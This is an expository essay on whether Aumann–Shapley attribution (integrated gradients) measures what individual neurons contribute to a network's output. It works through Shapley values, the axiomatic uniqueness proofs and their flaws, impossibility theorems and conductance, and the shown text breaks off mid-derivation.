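# Is marginal contribution the right measure of what a neuron contributes? Aumann–Shapley attribution and interactions between neurons

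## What it means for a neuron to contribute to an output

Aumann–Shapley attribution divides a function's output among its variables. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed it in game theory in the late 1960s and early 1970s to divide what a very large group of players earns together. Machine-learning researchers call the same formula integrated gradients. They mostly use it to score a neural network's inputs, for instance to find which pixels of a photograph led to a particular label, but it can also be applied to a layer inside the network. It then gives each neuron in the layer one number, and the numbers add up to the layer's whole effect on the output. One number may not be enough, however, to describe a neuron that affects the output only in combination with others.

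### Neurons, layers and baselines

A neural network computes an output from its input through a series of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's list of numbers into a new one. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the value at that position for a particular input. In a typical layer, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function. One common choice, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

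What researchers count as one neuron varies with the kind of network. Many image networks apply the same set of weights, called a filter, at every location in the picture, and Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, counted each whole filter as one neuron. A transformer language model alternates attention blocks, which carry information between word positions, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, count each value in the middle of an MLP as a neuron, before the final weights mix these values into the block's output. On a test of subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, the sets of these neurons that reproduced the model's behaviour were about a hundred times smaller than equivalent sets of output coordinates. Arora and colleagues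 suspect this is because the nonlinear function acts on each middle value separately, which makes the single neuron a natural unit.

To study one layer, cut the network there. Let H(x) be the list of activations in the layer for the input x, and let G be the rest of the network. The whole network is then

F(x) = G(H(x)).

F stands for a single number, such as the score for one label, or the score of the correct next word minus the score of a wrong one. H(x) is shortened to h, and hᵢ is the activation of neuron i. In a transformer, G also receives input through connections that skip the layer, and the analysis has to fix that input at its actual value.

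A neuron's contribution is a difference in the output relative to some point of comparison. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) motivates this by observing that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with a case where the cause is absent. The baseline b represents that absence. For the input of an image network, it might be a black picture; for a hidden layer, it is a list of reference activations, with bᵢ for neuron i. Ablating neuron i means replacing its activation hᵢ with bᵢ, running the rest of the network and seeing how the output changes.

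No rule determines what value an absent neuron should have. Researchers use zero, the neuron's average over a dataset, or its value on another input drawn at random. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that any such replacement deletes information about the input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing, and push later layers into states that never occurred in training. To see how much spoofing inflates the results, they searched for the constant replacement that increased the loss least. They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using a task in which the model completes a sentence with the right name. For the median attention head or MLP block, the loss under the best constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation.

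Those are large components. For sets of neurons, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports milder differences. The accuracy lost under mean ablation correlated with the accuracy lost under zero ablation at 0.80 to 0.98. Either way, a neuron's contribution is always relative to some baseline.

### Leave-one-out effects and Shapley values

A neuron's marginal contribution is the change in output from adding that neuron while the others stay as they are. This definition doesn't specify what state the others are in, which is partly why "marginal" is used for at least three different quantities.

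Let N be the set of all n neurons in the layer, and let v(S) be the output when the neurons in a subset S have their actual activations and the rest have their baseline activations. Then v(N) = G(h) and v(∅) = G(b).

The leave-one-out effect keeps every other neuron active:

Lᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i).

A single ablation measures a neuron's marginal contribution. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026), for example, describes a procedure that ablates each neuron independently, and calls the result the marginal effect. In a large language model, even this takes a lot of compute, because each of perhaps millions of neurons needs its own run. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore multiplies each activation by the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to that activation. The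 product estimates the effect of zeroing the neuron, and is exact only if the output changes at a constant rate as the activation goes to zero.

The Shapley value, which Shapley proposed in 1953, does not privilege the state in which everything else is on. Let the neurons switch on one at a time in some order, and credit each with the change in output when its turn comes. Then average the credit over all n! possible orders:

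φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(neurons before i, together with i) − v(neurons before i)].

In Shapley's setting the neurons are players, and v(S) is the value a coalition S can produce on its own. A two-player game might have v(neither) = 0, v(1) = 1, v(2) = 2 and v(both) = 5. Removing player 1 from the pair leaves 2, so the leave-one-out effect of player 1 is 5 − 2 = 3. For player 2 it is 5 − 1 = 4. The Shapley value averages what a player adds over the two orders in which the players can join. Player 1 adds 1 when first and 3 when second, so its Shapley value is 2. Player 2 adds 2 when first and 4 when second, so its Shapley value is 3.

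| | Worth alone | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Player 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Sum | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The players earn 5 together. Their leave-one-out effects sum to 7, their Shapley values to exactly 5. The discrepancy comes from the part of the earnings that exists only when both are present, the pairwise interaction:

I = v(both) − v(1 only) − v(2 only) + v(neither) = 5 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 2.

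Removing either player eliminates this surplus, so each leave-one-out effect includes all of it (1 + 2 and 2 + 2) and their sum counts it twice. The Shapley value gives each player half of the surplus.

The interaction can also be negative. Suppose two neurons detect the same thing and either suffices, so that v(1) = v(2) = v(both) = 1 and I = −1. Both leave-one-out effects are zero, because the remaining neuron is enough, and an experimenter who ablated them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. The Shapley values are ½ each. Leave-one-out effects can therefore sum to more or less than the total, while Shapley values always sum to v(N) − v(∅), because the successive changes in any one order have that sum and averaging over orders preserves it. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026), which applies these rules to large populations of social-media users, notes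 that leave-one-out fails only this one of the usual four requirements.

### The Aumann–Shapley attribution

Ablations and Shapley values treat a neuron as a switch, either at baseline or at its actual activation. Aumann–Shapley attribution treats the whole layer as if it were on a dimmer. All neurons rise together from baseline to actual value, so that at setting t, between 0 and 1, the activations are b + t(h − b). At each setting one asks how much the output would change if neuron i alone rose slightly further, and the neuron's score accumulates these small effects over the whole path:

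Aᵢ = (hᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂hᵢ (b + t(h − b)) dt.

The partial derivative ∂G/∂hᵢ is the marginal contribution in the economist's sense, the effect of a small increase in neuron i's activation with the others held fixed. The factor hᵢ − bᵢ is the total change in that activation. Along the path from b to h, each small change in output is the sum of the neurons' separate small effects, so the scores sum to G(h) − G(b), a property called completeness.

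The two-player game does not yet determine these scores, because it fixes the output only at four points and the formula needs the values in between. Let both activations run from 0 to 1. One function that fits the game is

G = h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₁h₂.

The derivatives along the path are 1 + 2t for neuron 1 and 2 + 2t for neuron 2, so the Aumann–Shapley scores are 2 and 3, the same as the Shapley values. But the function h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₁²h₂ also fits the game. Its derivatives are 1 + 4t² and 2 + 2t², and its scores are 7/3 and 8/3, which still sum to 5. Every on–off experiment gives identical results for the two functions, so the leave-one-out effects, the Shapley values and the interaction are the same for both. Only the Aumann–Shapley scores differ, because they depend on how the function behaves at intermediate activations.

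Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker case. Let the output be min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two values, with both baselines at 0 and actual values x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. The Shapley value is ½ for each. On the straight path, x₂ is always three times x₁, so slightly increasing x₂ never changes the output. The Aumann–Shapley rule therefore assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂, even though ablating x₂ would reduce the output to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one division over the other is somewhat subjective.

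All these differences disappear in a linear network, where a neuron's effect does not depend on the state of the others. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) notes that occlusion (ablation of one feature at a time), gradient times input and integrated gradients all equal the Shapley value for a linear model with a zero baseline. So the choice of rule matters only to the extent that G is nonlinear in individual variables or its variables interact.

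People have probably chosen between these rules as much by how much computation they take as by principle. An exact Shapley value requires v(S) for every subset of neurons, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra neuron. Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients scores all the variables at once with 20 to 300 calls to the network.

### From games to neural networks

The reason for using the straight path comes from game theory. In *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, Aumann and Shapley (1968) wanted to extend the 1953 value to games in which no individual player has special significance, as in economic models of mass phenomena. Their 1974 book, *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, set out the full theory for a continuum of players. Averaging over orders has no obvious meaning for a continuum, but having so many players makes the problem easier. When very many small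 players arrive in random order, those who have arrived by any given moment are almost certainly a fair cross-section of the population, called a "perfect sample". A player's value is then the marginal contribution to a perfect sample, averaged over all sample sizes.

The same reasoning applies to a layer of neurons. We can divide each neuron's rise from baseline to actual value into a thousand slices and treat each slice as a player. If the slices are added in random order, then by the time a third of them have been added, so have about a third of each neuron's slices, and nearly every order therefore stays close to the straight line from b to h. The Shapley values of neuron i's slices therefore add up to approximately Aᵢ. Neyman (2001) states the underlying result in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*. For a continuously differentiable function, the Shapley values of sufficiently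 small players come arbitrarily close to the integral along the diagonal.

Aumann–Shapley attribution is thus a Shapley value computed over slices of neurons rather than whole neurons. This explains the fractions above. In the term 2h₁²h₂, the slices of neuron 1 interact with one another as well as with those of neuron 2, so neuron 1 receives two thirds of the joint surplus. The analogy is imperfect because a real layer has finitely many neurons, some of which may matter a great deal on their own, and because ReLU networks have creases where no derivative exists. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) with both variables rising from 0 to 1. The whole path lies on the crease, so the attribution is undefined.

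Economists adopted the formula to divide a project's cost among its participants, treating the cost as a function of their demands. Sundararajan and colleagues brought it into machine learning in 2017 under the name integrated gradients. They identified it with the Aumann–Shapley method and argued from axioms that it is the natural choice, though others have since found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. Their method scored only inputs. A year later, Dhamdhere and colleagues extended it to hidden neurons with a score called conductance, the share of the input attribution that flows through a given neuron.

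Suppose two neurons in a layer score 2 and 3. They could be the pair from the two-player game, which produce 1 and 2 alone and 5 together, or they could produce 2 and 3 alone and 5 together, with no interaction. Both cases give the same Shapley values, and the same Aumann–Shapley scores if the joint effect is a simple product. But ablating the second neuron lowers the output by 4 in the first case and by 3 in the second. The scores therefore don't show whether a neuron's effect depends on the other neuron.

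Joint contributions may be more common near the input, because neurons there tend to respond to local features that later layers combine into objects or meanings. In the earliest image-network layer that Dhamdhere and colleagues examined, a filter that highlights glare scored highly on photographs with different labels. Glare does not identify any object, so the filter presumably adds to the evidence for a label jointly with other filters. When does one number per neuron describe what the neuron does, and does the answer depend on the layer?

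## The axioms behind Aumann–Shapley attribution

Sundararajan and colleagues brought Aumann–Shapley attribution into machine learning and defended it with axioms, conditions that any reasonable division of the output ought to meet. If only one rule meets all the axioms, anyone who accepts them has to accept the rule. The original papers mostly state the axioms for a network's inputs, but they are conditions on functions, so they apply equally to G, the part of the network above a chosen layer, with that layer's neurons as its variables.

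### Seven conditions on a score

In the table, a neuron's slope is the partial derivative ∂G/∂hᵢ, and its score per unit is its score divided by hᵢ − bᵢ. The baselines bᵢ are zero in the examples.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores sum to G(h) − G(b). | If the output rises from 0 to 5, two neurons may score 2 and 3 but not 3 and 4. |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their separate scores. | Doubling the output doubles every score. |
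| Dummy | A neuron that never affects the output scores zero. | In G = h₁², neuron 2 scores 0. |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function give the same scores. | h₁ + h₁ and 2h₁ give neuron 1 the same score. |
| Non-decreasing positivity | If moving any neuron towards its actual activation never lowers the output, no score is negative. | In G = h₁h₂, with both activations rising from 0 to 1, neither neuron may score below 0. |
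| Proportionality | If the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the activations, scores are proportional to activations. | In G = (h₁ + h₂)³ with activations 1 and 3, the scores are 16 and 48. |
| Symmetric monotonicity | If neuron i's slope in one function is nowhere greater than neuron j's slope in another, its score per unit is no greater either. A neuron that stays at baseline scores zero. | In G = 2h₁ + 3h₂, neuron 1 may not score more per unit than neuron 2. |

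Proportionality comes from cost accounting. When the cost of a batch depends only on the total quantity, the obvious choice is to price every unit at the average cost. The paper *Cost sharing* describes Aumann–Shapley prices as the natural extension of average-cost pricing to many products, and credits Billera and Heath and Mirman and Tauman with proving in 1982 that five properties of this kind determine the prices. For goods that come in whole units, *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method* (2005) obtains the prices as a Shapley value in which every unit is a separate player. In the table's example, four identical players then share 64 equally, so the neuron with one unit receives 16 and the neuron with three units receives 48. If the two neurons are the players instead, their Shapley values are 19 and 45, which violates proportionality.

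Completeness takes only a few lines to verify. Let g(t) = G(b + t(h − b)) be the output when the dimmer is at setting t. By the chain rule,

g′(t) = Σᵢ (hᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂G/∂hᵢ (b + t(h − b)).

Integrating the i-th term from 0 to 1 gives Aᵢ. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

Σᵢ Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ g′(t) dt = g(1) − g(0) = G(h) − G(b).

ReLU creases don't invalidate the argument as long as the path crosses them only at isolated points, because the output is continuous there. The argument also doesn't require the path to be straight.

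### What the common axioms leave open

Any route γ(t) from b to h through the space of activations defines a path attribution, with the score

∫₀¹ ∂G/∂hᵢ (γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t) dt.

A path is monotone if no activation reverses direction along it. The Shapley value is the average of the attributions along n! monotone paths, each of which switches the neurons on one at a time.

*Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (Friedman, 2004) gives a direct proof that averages of monotone path methods are the only cost-sharing methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy. The proof assumes that the cost is zero when nobody demands anything, is continuously differentiable and never falls when a demand rises, and that nobody pays a negative share.

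The three most widely accepted axioms settle the neurons' separate effects but leave the division of their interaction completely open. Suppose both activations go from 0 to 1 in the function that fitted the two-player game, G = h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₁h₂. Every monotone path gives neuron 1 at least 1 and neuron 2 at least 2, which are their separate effects. If neuron 1 rises first, the scores are 1 and 4. If neuron 2 rises first, they are 3 and 2, and other monotone paths produce everything in between. Anything that singles out the straight path must therefore do so by specifying how to divide credit for joint effects.

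### Why the 2017 uniqueness claim failed

Sundararajan and colleagues argued in two steps, both of which have counterexamples. First, they cited Friedman for the claim that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. Then they argued that the straight path is the only path that preserves symmetry, meaning that two neurons get equal scores if they have equal activations and equal baselines and swapping them never changes the output.

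Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found a problem with the first step. Friedman's theorem is about costs that never fall and shares that are never negative, but a neural network's output can go down as well as up, so its scores must be allowed to be negative. Allowing negative scores also allows paths that double back. Let G = h₁h₂, with baseline (0, 0) and actual activations (1, 0), and take the path from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), then down to (1, 0). On the first leg, neuron 2 rises while neuron 1 is off, so the output stays at 0. On the second, neuron 1 rises and gets a score of 1. On the third, neuron 2 falls back and gets a score of −1, even though its actual activation equals its baseline. The scores sum to zero, as completeness requires, and the method satisfies the other three axioms too. But a monotone path between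 the same endpoints stays on the axis where the output is zero, so it gives both neurons a score of 0.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired this step with non-decreasing positivity. Their proof adds to G a linear function steep enough that the sum never decreases, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then uses linearity to subtract the added part. It shows that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average over monotone paths. The four axioms of 2017 may still allow only averages over paths, if the paths can double back, but this is an open conjecture.

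The second step fails because the symmetry condition only applies when two neurons move by the same amount. Lerma and Lucas pointed this out in 2021, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a path that is straight in those cases and curved otherwise:

γᵢ(t) = bᵢ + (hᵢ − bᵢ) × t^((hᵢ − bᵢ)²).

For G = h₁h₂ with zero baselines and activations 1 and ½, the straight path gives each neuron ¼. The curved path, on which neuron 2 runs ahead of neuron 1, gives neuron 1 a score of 2/5 and neuron 2 a score of 1/10. A stronger symmetry condition, which also compares neurons with different activations, is not enough either.

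Even without these problems, the claim would not have ruled out the Shapley value, which satisfies all the 2017 axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this but set the Shapley value aside because of how much computation it needs.

### Four characterizations

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then proved that Aumann–Shapley attribution is unique under each of four sets of conditions. These sets don't all exclude the Shapley value for the same reason, and the reasons help show what each theorem assumes.

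| Starting point | Conditions | What excludes the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | A single monotone path; symmetry; affine scale invariance | It averages many paths |
| Proportionality | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Proportionality |
| Symmetric monotonicity | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | Symmetric monotonicity |
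| Products | A rule for dividing products of powers; continuity | The division rule |

Affine scale invariance means that changing units, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius, doesn't change the scores. A path method that satisfies it must use the same shape of path for all activations, because rescaling can turn any baseline and activations into all zeros and all ones, ignoring neurons that don't move. Between all zeros and all ones, every neuron moves by the same amount, so symmetry applies and rules out any path on which one neuron gets ahead of another, leaving only the straight line. The curved path above violates scale invariance because its curvature depends on how far each neuron moves.

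This first theorem is the closest to what Sundararajan and colleagues intended, but it excludes the Shapley value only by requiring a single path. Using a single path takes less computation, but it's hard to see why accuracy would require it. Proportionality is a more substantive requirement, though Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining a network. Dollars that investors put into a common fund are interchangeable, but it's much less clear whether a unit of one neuron's activation is comparable to a unit of another's.

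The product theorem starts with how to divide a term such as h₁¹⁰⁰h₂ between two neurons. The Shapley value splits it equally, while Aumann–Shapley attribution divides it in proportion to the exponents, giving neuron 1 a share of 100/101 and neuron 2 a share of 1/101. If one divides every product of powers this way and requires the scores of a smooth function to be the limit of the scores of its Taylor approximations, the Aumann–Shapley formula follows. The theorem covers only smooth functions, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also show that the scores converge to those of the original ReLU network when each ReLU is replaced with a smooth approximation that is gradually sharpened, provided the straight path avoids the creases almost everywhere.

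### Symmetric monotonicity

The remaining theorem is adapted from Young's *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation* (1985). Young considered a firm dividing the cost of shared facilities among its products. Any accounting method gives product managers an incentive to alter production to their own advantage, so he thought the method should reward efficiency by lowering a product's unit cost when its marginal cost falls at every level of production. He showed that only one symmetric method does this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn applied the idea to networks, replacing marginal cost with the slope and unit cost with the score per unit.

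To illustrate the proof, let G = h₁²h₂ and let both activations go from 0 to 1, so the output to divide between the two neurons is 1.

1. Start with a simpler function, h₂³/3. Neuron 1 has no effect, so by dummy it scores 0, and by completeness neuron 2 scores 1/3.
2. In that function, neuron 2's slope is h₂². In the function h₁h₂², neuron 1's slope is also h₂². Equal slopes mean equal scores by symmetric monotonicity (apply the inequality in both directions), so neuron 1 scores 1/3 in h₁h₂². Completeness leaves 2/3 for neuron 2.
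3. Neuron 2's slope in h₁h₂² is 2h₁h₂, which is also neuron 1's slope in h₁²h₂. So neuron 1 scores 2/3 in G, and neuron 2 gets the remaining 1/3.

The integral gives the same two thirds and one third. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend this step by induction to every product of powers, moving one power at a time from one neuron to another. Linearity extends the result to all polynomials. For a general smooth G, they approximate neuron i's slope with one polynomial slightly below it and another slightly above it. By symmetric monotonicity, the neuron's score lies between the two resulting scores, which converge to the Aumann–Shapley integral. For ReLU networks, which have creases, they either add non-decreasing positivity or restate symmetric monotonicity using small finite changes instead of slopes.

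The Shapley value fails this axiom. Neuron 1's slope in h₁³h₂ and neuron 2's slope in (3/2)h₁²h₂² are both 3h₁²h₂. With activations of 1, their Shapley values are ½ and ¾, respectively, while their Aumann–Shapley scores are both ¾.

I think this argument shouldn't do much to persuade someone who doubts that marginal contribution is the right measure. Step 2 transfers a score from one function to another purely because the slopes match, and the axiom already requires scores to follow marginal effects. The theorem then determines how to average those effects, which is a real result, but it can't also justify following them. A similar principle about whole players leads to the Shapley value instead, which is the only symmetric and complete rule under which a player's share never falls when its contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. Slopes and whole-player contributions are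 both marginal, so the resulting rule depends on which one the principle uses.

Young's own justification doesn't apply to neurons either, because a neuron can't respond to its score the way a manager can respond to a lower unit cost by running a product line more efficiently. There is also more than one way to state marginality as an axiom. In a 1997 working paper, Friedman studied a stricter version and found that none of the standard cost-sharing methods satisfies it.

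Lundstrom and colleagues prove that linearity and dummy alone make a neuron's score depend only on its slope, the baseline and the activations, so the reliance on marginal effects does not come only from this one axiom. Suppose neuron i has the same slope in two differentiable functions. Then it has no effect on their difference, so by dummy it scores zero there, and by linearity its scores in the two functions are equal. Leave-one-out effects, which accumulate neuron i's slope while every other neuron is fully on, also satisfy both axioms but not completeness. So scores that reflect something other than marginal effects must violate linearity or dummy, and linearity is easier to give up. A neuron's percentage share of the total, for example, depends on what the other neurons do, and it violates linearity because it stays the same when the output doubles.

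### The argument from a change of coordinates

*Interpretability*, a 2024 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, derives the straight path differently. It adds a fifth axiom, consistency under coordinate transformations, to the four from 2017. A layer's activations can be described along new perpendicular axes, the first of which points straight from the baseline to the actual activations. Nothing changes along the other axes between those two points, so the fifth axiom requires the first axis to receive the whole score and the others nothing.

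The motivation is that a hidden layer has no privileged set of axes, so an attribution that depends on the choice of axes could mislead. This argument is less convincing for the middle of an MLP, where Arora and colleagues suspect that single neurons are natural units.

The straight path satisfies the axiom, since it never moves along the other axes. To show that no other path does, the post uses the test function

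G = y₁ × exp(−d²),

where y₁ is the distance travelled along the first axis and d is the distance from the straight line. On a monotone path, y₁ never decreases. If the path bends away from the line, some of the rise in y₁ happens where its slope, exp(−d²), is below 1. The first axis then gets less than the full change in output, and by completeness the rest goes to the other axes. With baseline (0, 0) and activations (1, 1), raising one neuron fully and then the other gives the first axis 1.21 out of a total of 1.41. The opposite order gives the same numbers, so the Shapley value, which averages the two, fails too.

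That much of the sketch works, but its explanation of why an average of bent paths can't pass isn't quite right. It relies on monotone paths never leading to negative scores, but a path that is monotone in the neurons' own coordinates goes out and comes back in the new ones, where negative scores are possible. The argument works without this claim, because every bent path gives the first axis too low a score, and averaging scores that are all too low can't correct them.

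A larger gap comes at the start, where Apollo Research relies on Friedman for the claim that the first four axioms leave only averages of monotone paths. Lundstrom and colleagues had already refuted that claim. The four axioms don't suffice without non-decreasing positivity, because the detour from (0, 0) to (1, 0) satisfies all of them. On a path that doubles back, y₁ can fall as well as rise, so the argument from the test function no longer works.

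Applying the fifth axiom to every function G, instead of a single test function, can close most of this gap. The score along another axis adds up the slope times the movement in that direction over the path. Choosing G can make this slope any smooth function, including one that is positive where the path moves outwards and zero where it returns. The score is therefore zero for every G only if the outward and return movements cancel at each point, and a path like that gives the same scores as the straight line. The same reasoning covers averages of paths. It doesn't cover other methods, and the open conjecture leaves it unknown whether any exist.

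A more basic difficulty is that applying the same method in new coordinates can mean two things. The argument assumes that one keeps the same curve through activation space and relabels the axes, but one could also run the method again along the new axes. The Shapley value then switches on one new axis at a time, and since only the first differs between start and finish, that axis receives all the credit. Every monotone path method satisfies the axiom on this reading, because moving along an axis whose start and finish coincide would require turning back, which a monotone path can't do. So the axiom selects the straight path only if one already assumes that the path is a fixed curve that shouldn't depend on the axes, and anyone who accepts that is already close to accepting a straight line.

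### The dispute over completeness

One commenter on the post tentatively rejected completeness, saying that no sensible rule can achieve it. The commenter also saw no need for the slope at the baseline to matter, and applied the same objection to attribution in general, including credit for decisions.

 

The post's author asked whether this scepticism also applied to Shapley values in ordinary games, and replied that scores hardly count as attributions unless they are bounded in some way. The author was not very confident either.

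Boundedness is a weak defence of completeness, because completeness bounds only the sum of the scores. Lundstrom and colleagues describe a path that circles the edge of the unit square n times before going straight from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For G = h₁h₂, the scores are ½ + n and ½ − n, which sum to 1 however large n is. Non-decreasing positivity rules out negative scores here, and non-negative scores that sum to 1 must each lie between 0 and 1. Leave-one-out effects are bounded even though they aren't complete, because none can exceed the difference between the network's highest and lowest outputs.

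*Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings* offers a better reason for completeness. With completeness, each score is a definite part of a definite change in output, so a reader can interpret the scores for one input without comparing them with scores for other inputs. That is useful for dividing a total among neurons, but it matters less for finding which neurons the output depends on. Apollo Research itself gives up completeness when it combines scores over a dataset by taking the square root of the mean squared score, and it reports that the result seems workable.

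*The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* (Samet and Tauman, 1982) characterizes a family of pricing rules that includes both marginal-cost prices and Aumann–Shapley prices. Strengthening one axiom gives marginal-cost prices, which for a neuron would be the slope at its actual activation. Requiring the prices to cover the cost gives Aumann–Shapley prices. Completeness, the equivalent requirement for neurons, is therefore the reason to average slopes along a path rather than use the slope at the actual activation. It also forces any interaction into the individual scores, whereas a rule that scored pairs separately could report it as an interaction.

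### What the impossibility theorems prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) use completeness and linearity to criticize the methods that satisfy them. They ask whether a score reveals how the output responds when one variable changes within some distance δ of its actual value, including whether raising the variable increases the output and whether the output responds at all. People often read scores as answers to these questions. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

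Even with a single neuron, and so no interactions, the score doesn't show how the output changes near the neuron's actual activation. Suppose the neuron goes from 0 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 2 and then falls back to 1. By completeness the neuron scores 1, yet raising its activation further lowers the output. A function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 would give the same score, because with one variable the score depends only on the output at the endpoints.

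The general theorem applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each variable, each variable's score depends only on its own function. Under any such method, for any local behaviour and any score, some model has both. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to continue the local behaviour in piecewise linear ways. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption. It follows that no test based on the score can guarantee a better trade-off between false alarms and misses than random guessing.

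The guarantee is a worst case over all models in the class, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each, varied single features by up to 10% of their range, and compared the changes in output with the attribution scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simple gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. These experiments scored inputs, so they are only indirect evidence about hidden neurons.

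Some such questions can be answered despite the theorems. In a linear model, the scores recover the behaviour exactly. For a sufficiently small change, the gradient at the actual value is reliable. Running the model repeatedly with altered values always works eventually, but it can take many runs. For ten features and a model whose output changes at a limited rate, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect sensitivity to a 5% change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

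The theorem doesn't cover ablation to the baseline, because the baseline has to lie outside the neighbourhood. Interactions between neurons can still make scores misleading about such an ablation, as with the two pairs of neurons that had the same scores, 2 and 3.

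## Extending the attribution from inputs to hidden layers

The simplest way to score a hidden layer is to treat its activations as the inputs of G and integrate along a straight line from b to h. Dhamdhere and colleagues instead started from the scores that integrated gradients assigns to the network's inputs and worked out how much of each score passes through each neuron. The two methods can disagree, but only if the neurons interact.

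### Conductance

Let z be the baseline input. Integrated gradients gives input k the score

(xₖ − zₖ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xₖ (z + t(x − z)) dt.

If every effect of the input on the output passes through the layer, the chain rule splits the slope into one term per neuron:

∂F/∂xₖ = Σᵢ ∂G/∂hᵢ × ∂hᵢ/∂xₖ.

Substituting this into the integral splits the input's score in the same way:

Cₖᵢ = (xₖ − zₖ) × ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂hᵢ × ∂hᵢ/∂xₖ dt.

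These pieces form a grid with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Each row sums to that input's integrated-gradients score, and each column sums to Cᵢ, the neuron's conductance. The whole grid sums to F(x) − F(z), so conductance is complete in every layer. Dhamdhere and colleagues add that it satisfies linearity and dummy, and that a neuron also scores zero if it doesn't respond to the inputs. They describe splitting integrated gradients by the chain rule as mathematically natural, but don't claim that conductance is the only rule with these properties.

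Lundstrom and colleagues use the grid to find the neurons responsible for the score of one region of a picture, such as a face, by summing each column over only the inputs in that region. But filling in the whole grid takes a derivative for every pair of input and neuron, and Dhamdhere and colleagues reported that their implementation didn't scale well.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a shortcut, which also makes it clearer what conductance measures. Let γ(t) = H(z + t(x − z)) be the layer's activations when the input is a fraction t of the way from z to x. Input k changes at the constant rate xₖ − zₖ, so neuron i's activation changes at the rate

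γᵢ′(t) = Σₖ (xₖ − zₖ) × ∂hᵢ/∂xₖ.

This is the sum over inputs that appears in the conductance formula, which therefore becomes

Cᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂hᵢ (γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t) dt.

Conductance is thus a path attribution on the layer, taken along the curve that the activations trace while the input moves in a straight line. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) describes this curve as a straight line warped by the nonlinear map from input to layer. To compute a neuron's score, we run the network at a series of points between z and x. At each point we multiply the slope of the output with respect to the neuron by the change in its activation since the previous point, and we add up the products. This doesn't require the derivative of any neuron with respect to an input.

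### Where the curve and the straight line disagree

Suppose the network has a single input x and a layer of two neurons with activations h₁ = x and h₂ = x². The output is their product, G = h₁h₂. As x goes from 0 to 1, both activations and the output also go from 0 to 1.

As the input rises, the activations are t and t². The slope of G with respect to neuron 1 is h₂ = t², and neuron 1 rises at rate 1. The slope with respect to neuron 2 is h₁ = t, and neuron 2 rises at rate 2t. The conductances are therefore

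C₁ = ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3 and C₂ = ∫₀¹ t × 2t dt = 2/3.

On the straight line in activation space, both activations equal t, both slopes equal t, and each neuron scores ½.

Neuron 2 has the higher conductance because it rises mostly late, when neuron 1 is already high and a small increase in neuron 2 has a large effect. As a function of the input, the output is x³, and two of its three factors of x pass through neuron 2. The neurons can't be distinguished from the layer alone, because there the output is the product of two equal activations.

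The gap of 1/6 between the two scores has a precise source. At a given value of h₁, the other activation is h₁ on the straight line and h₁² on the curve. Neuron 1's slope differs between those two points by the integral of the slope's own rate of change as h₂ varies:

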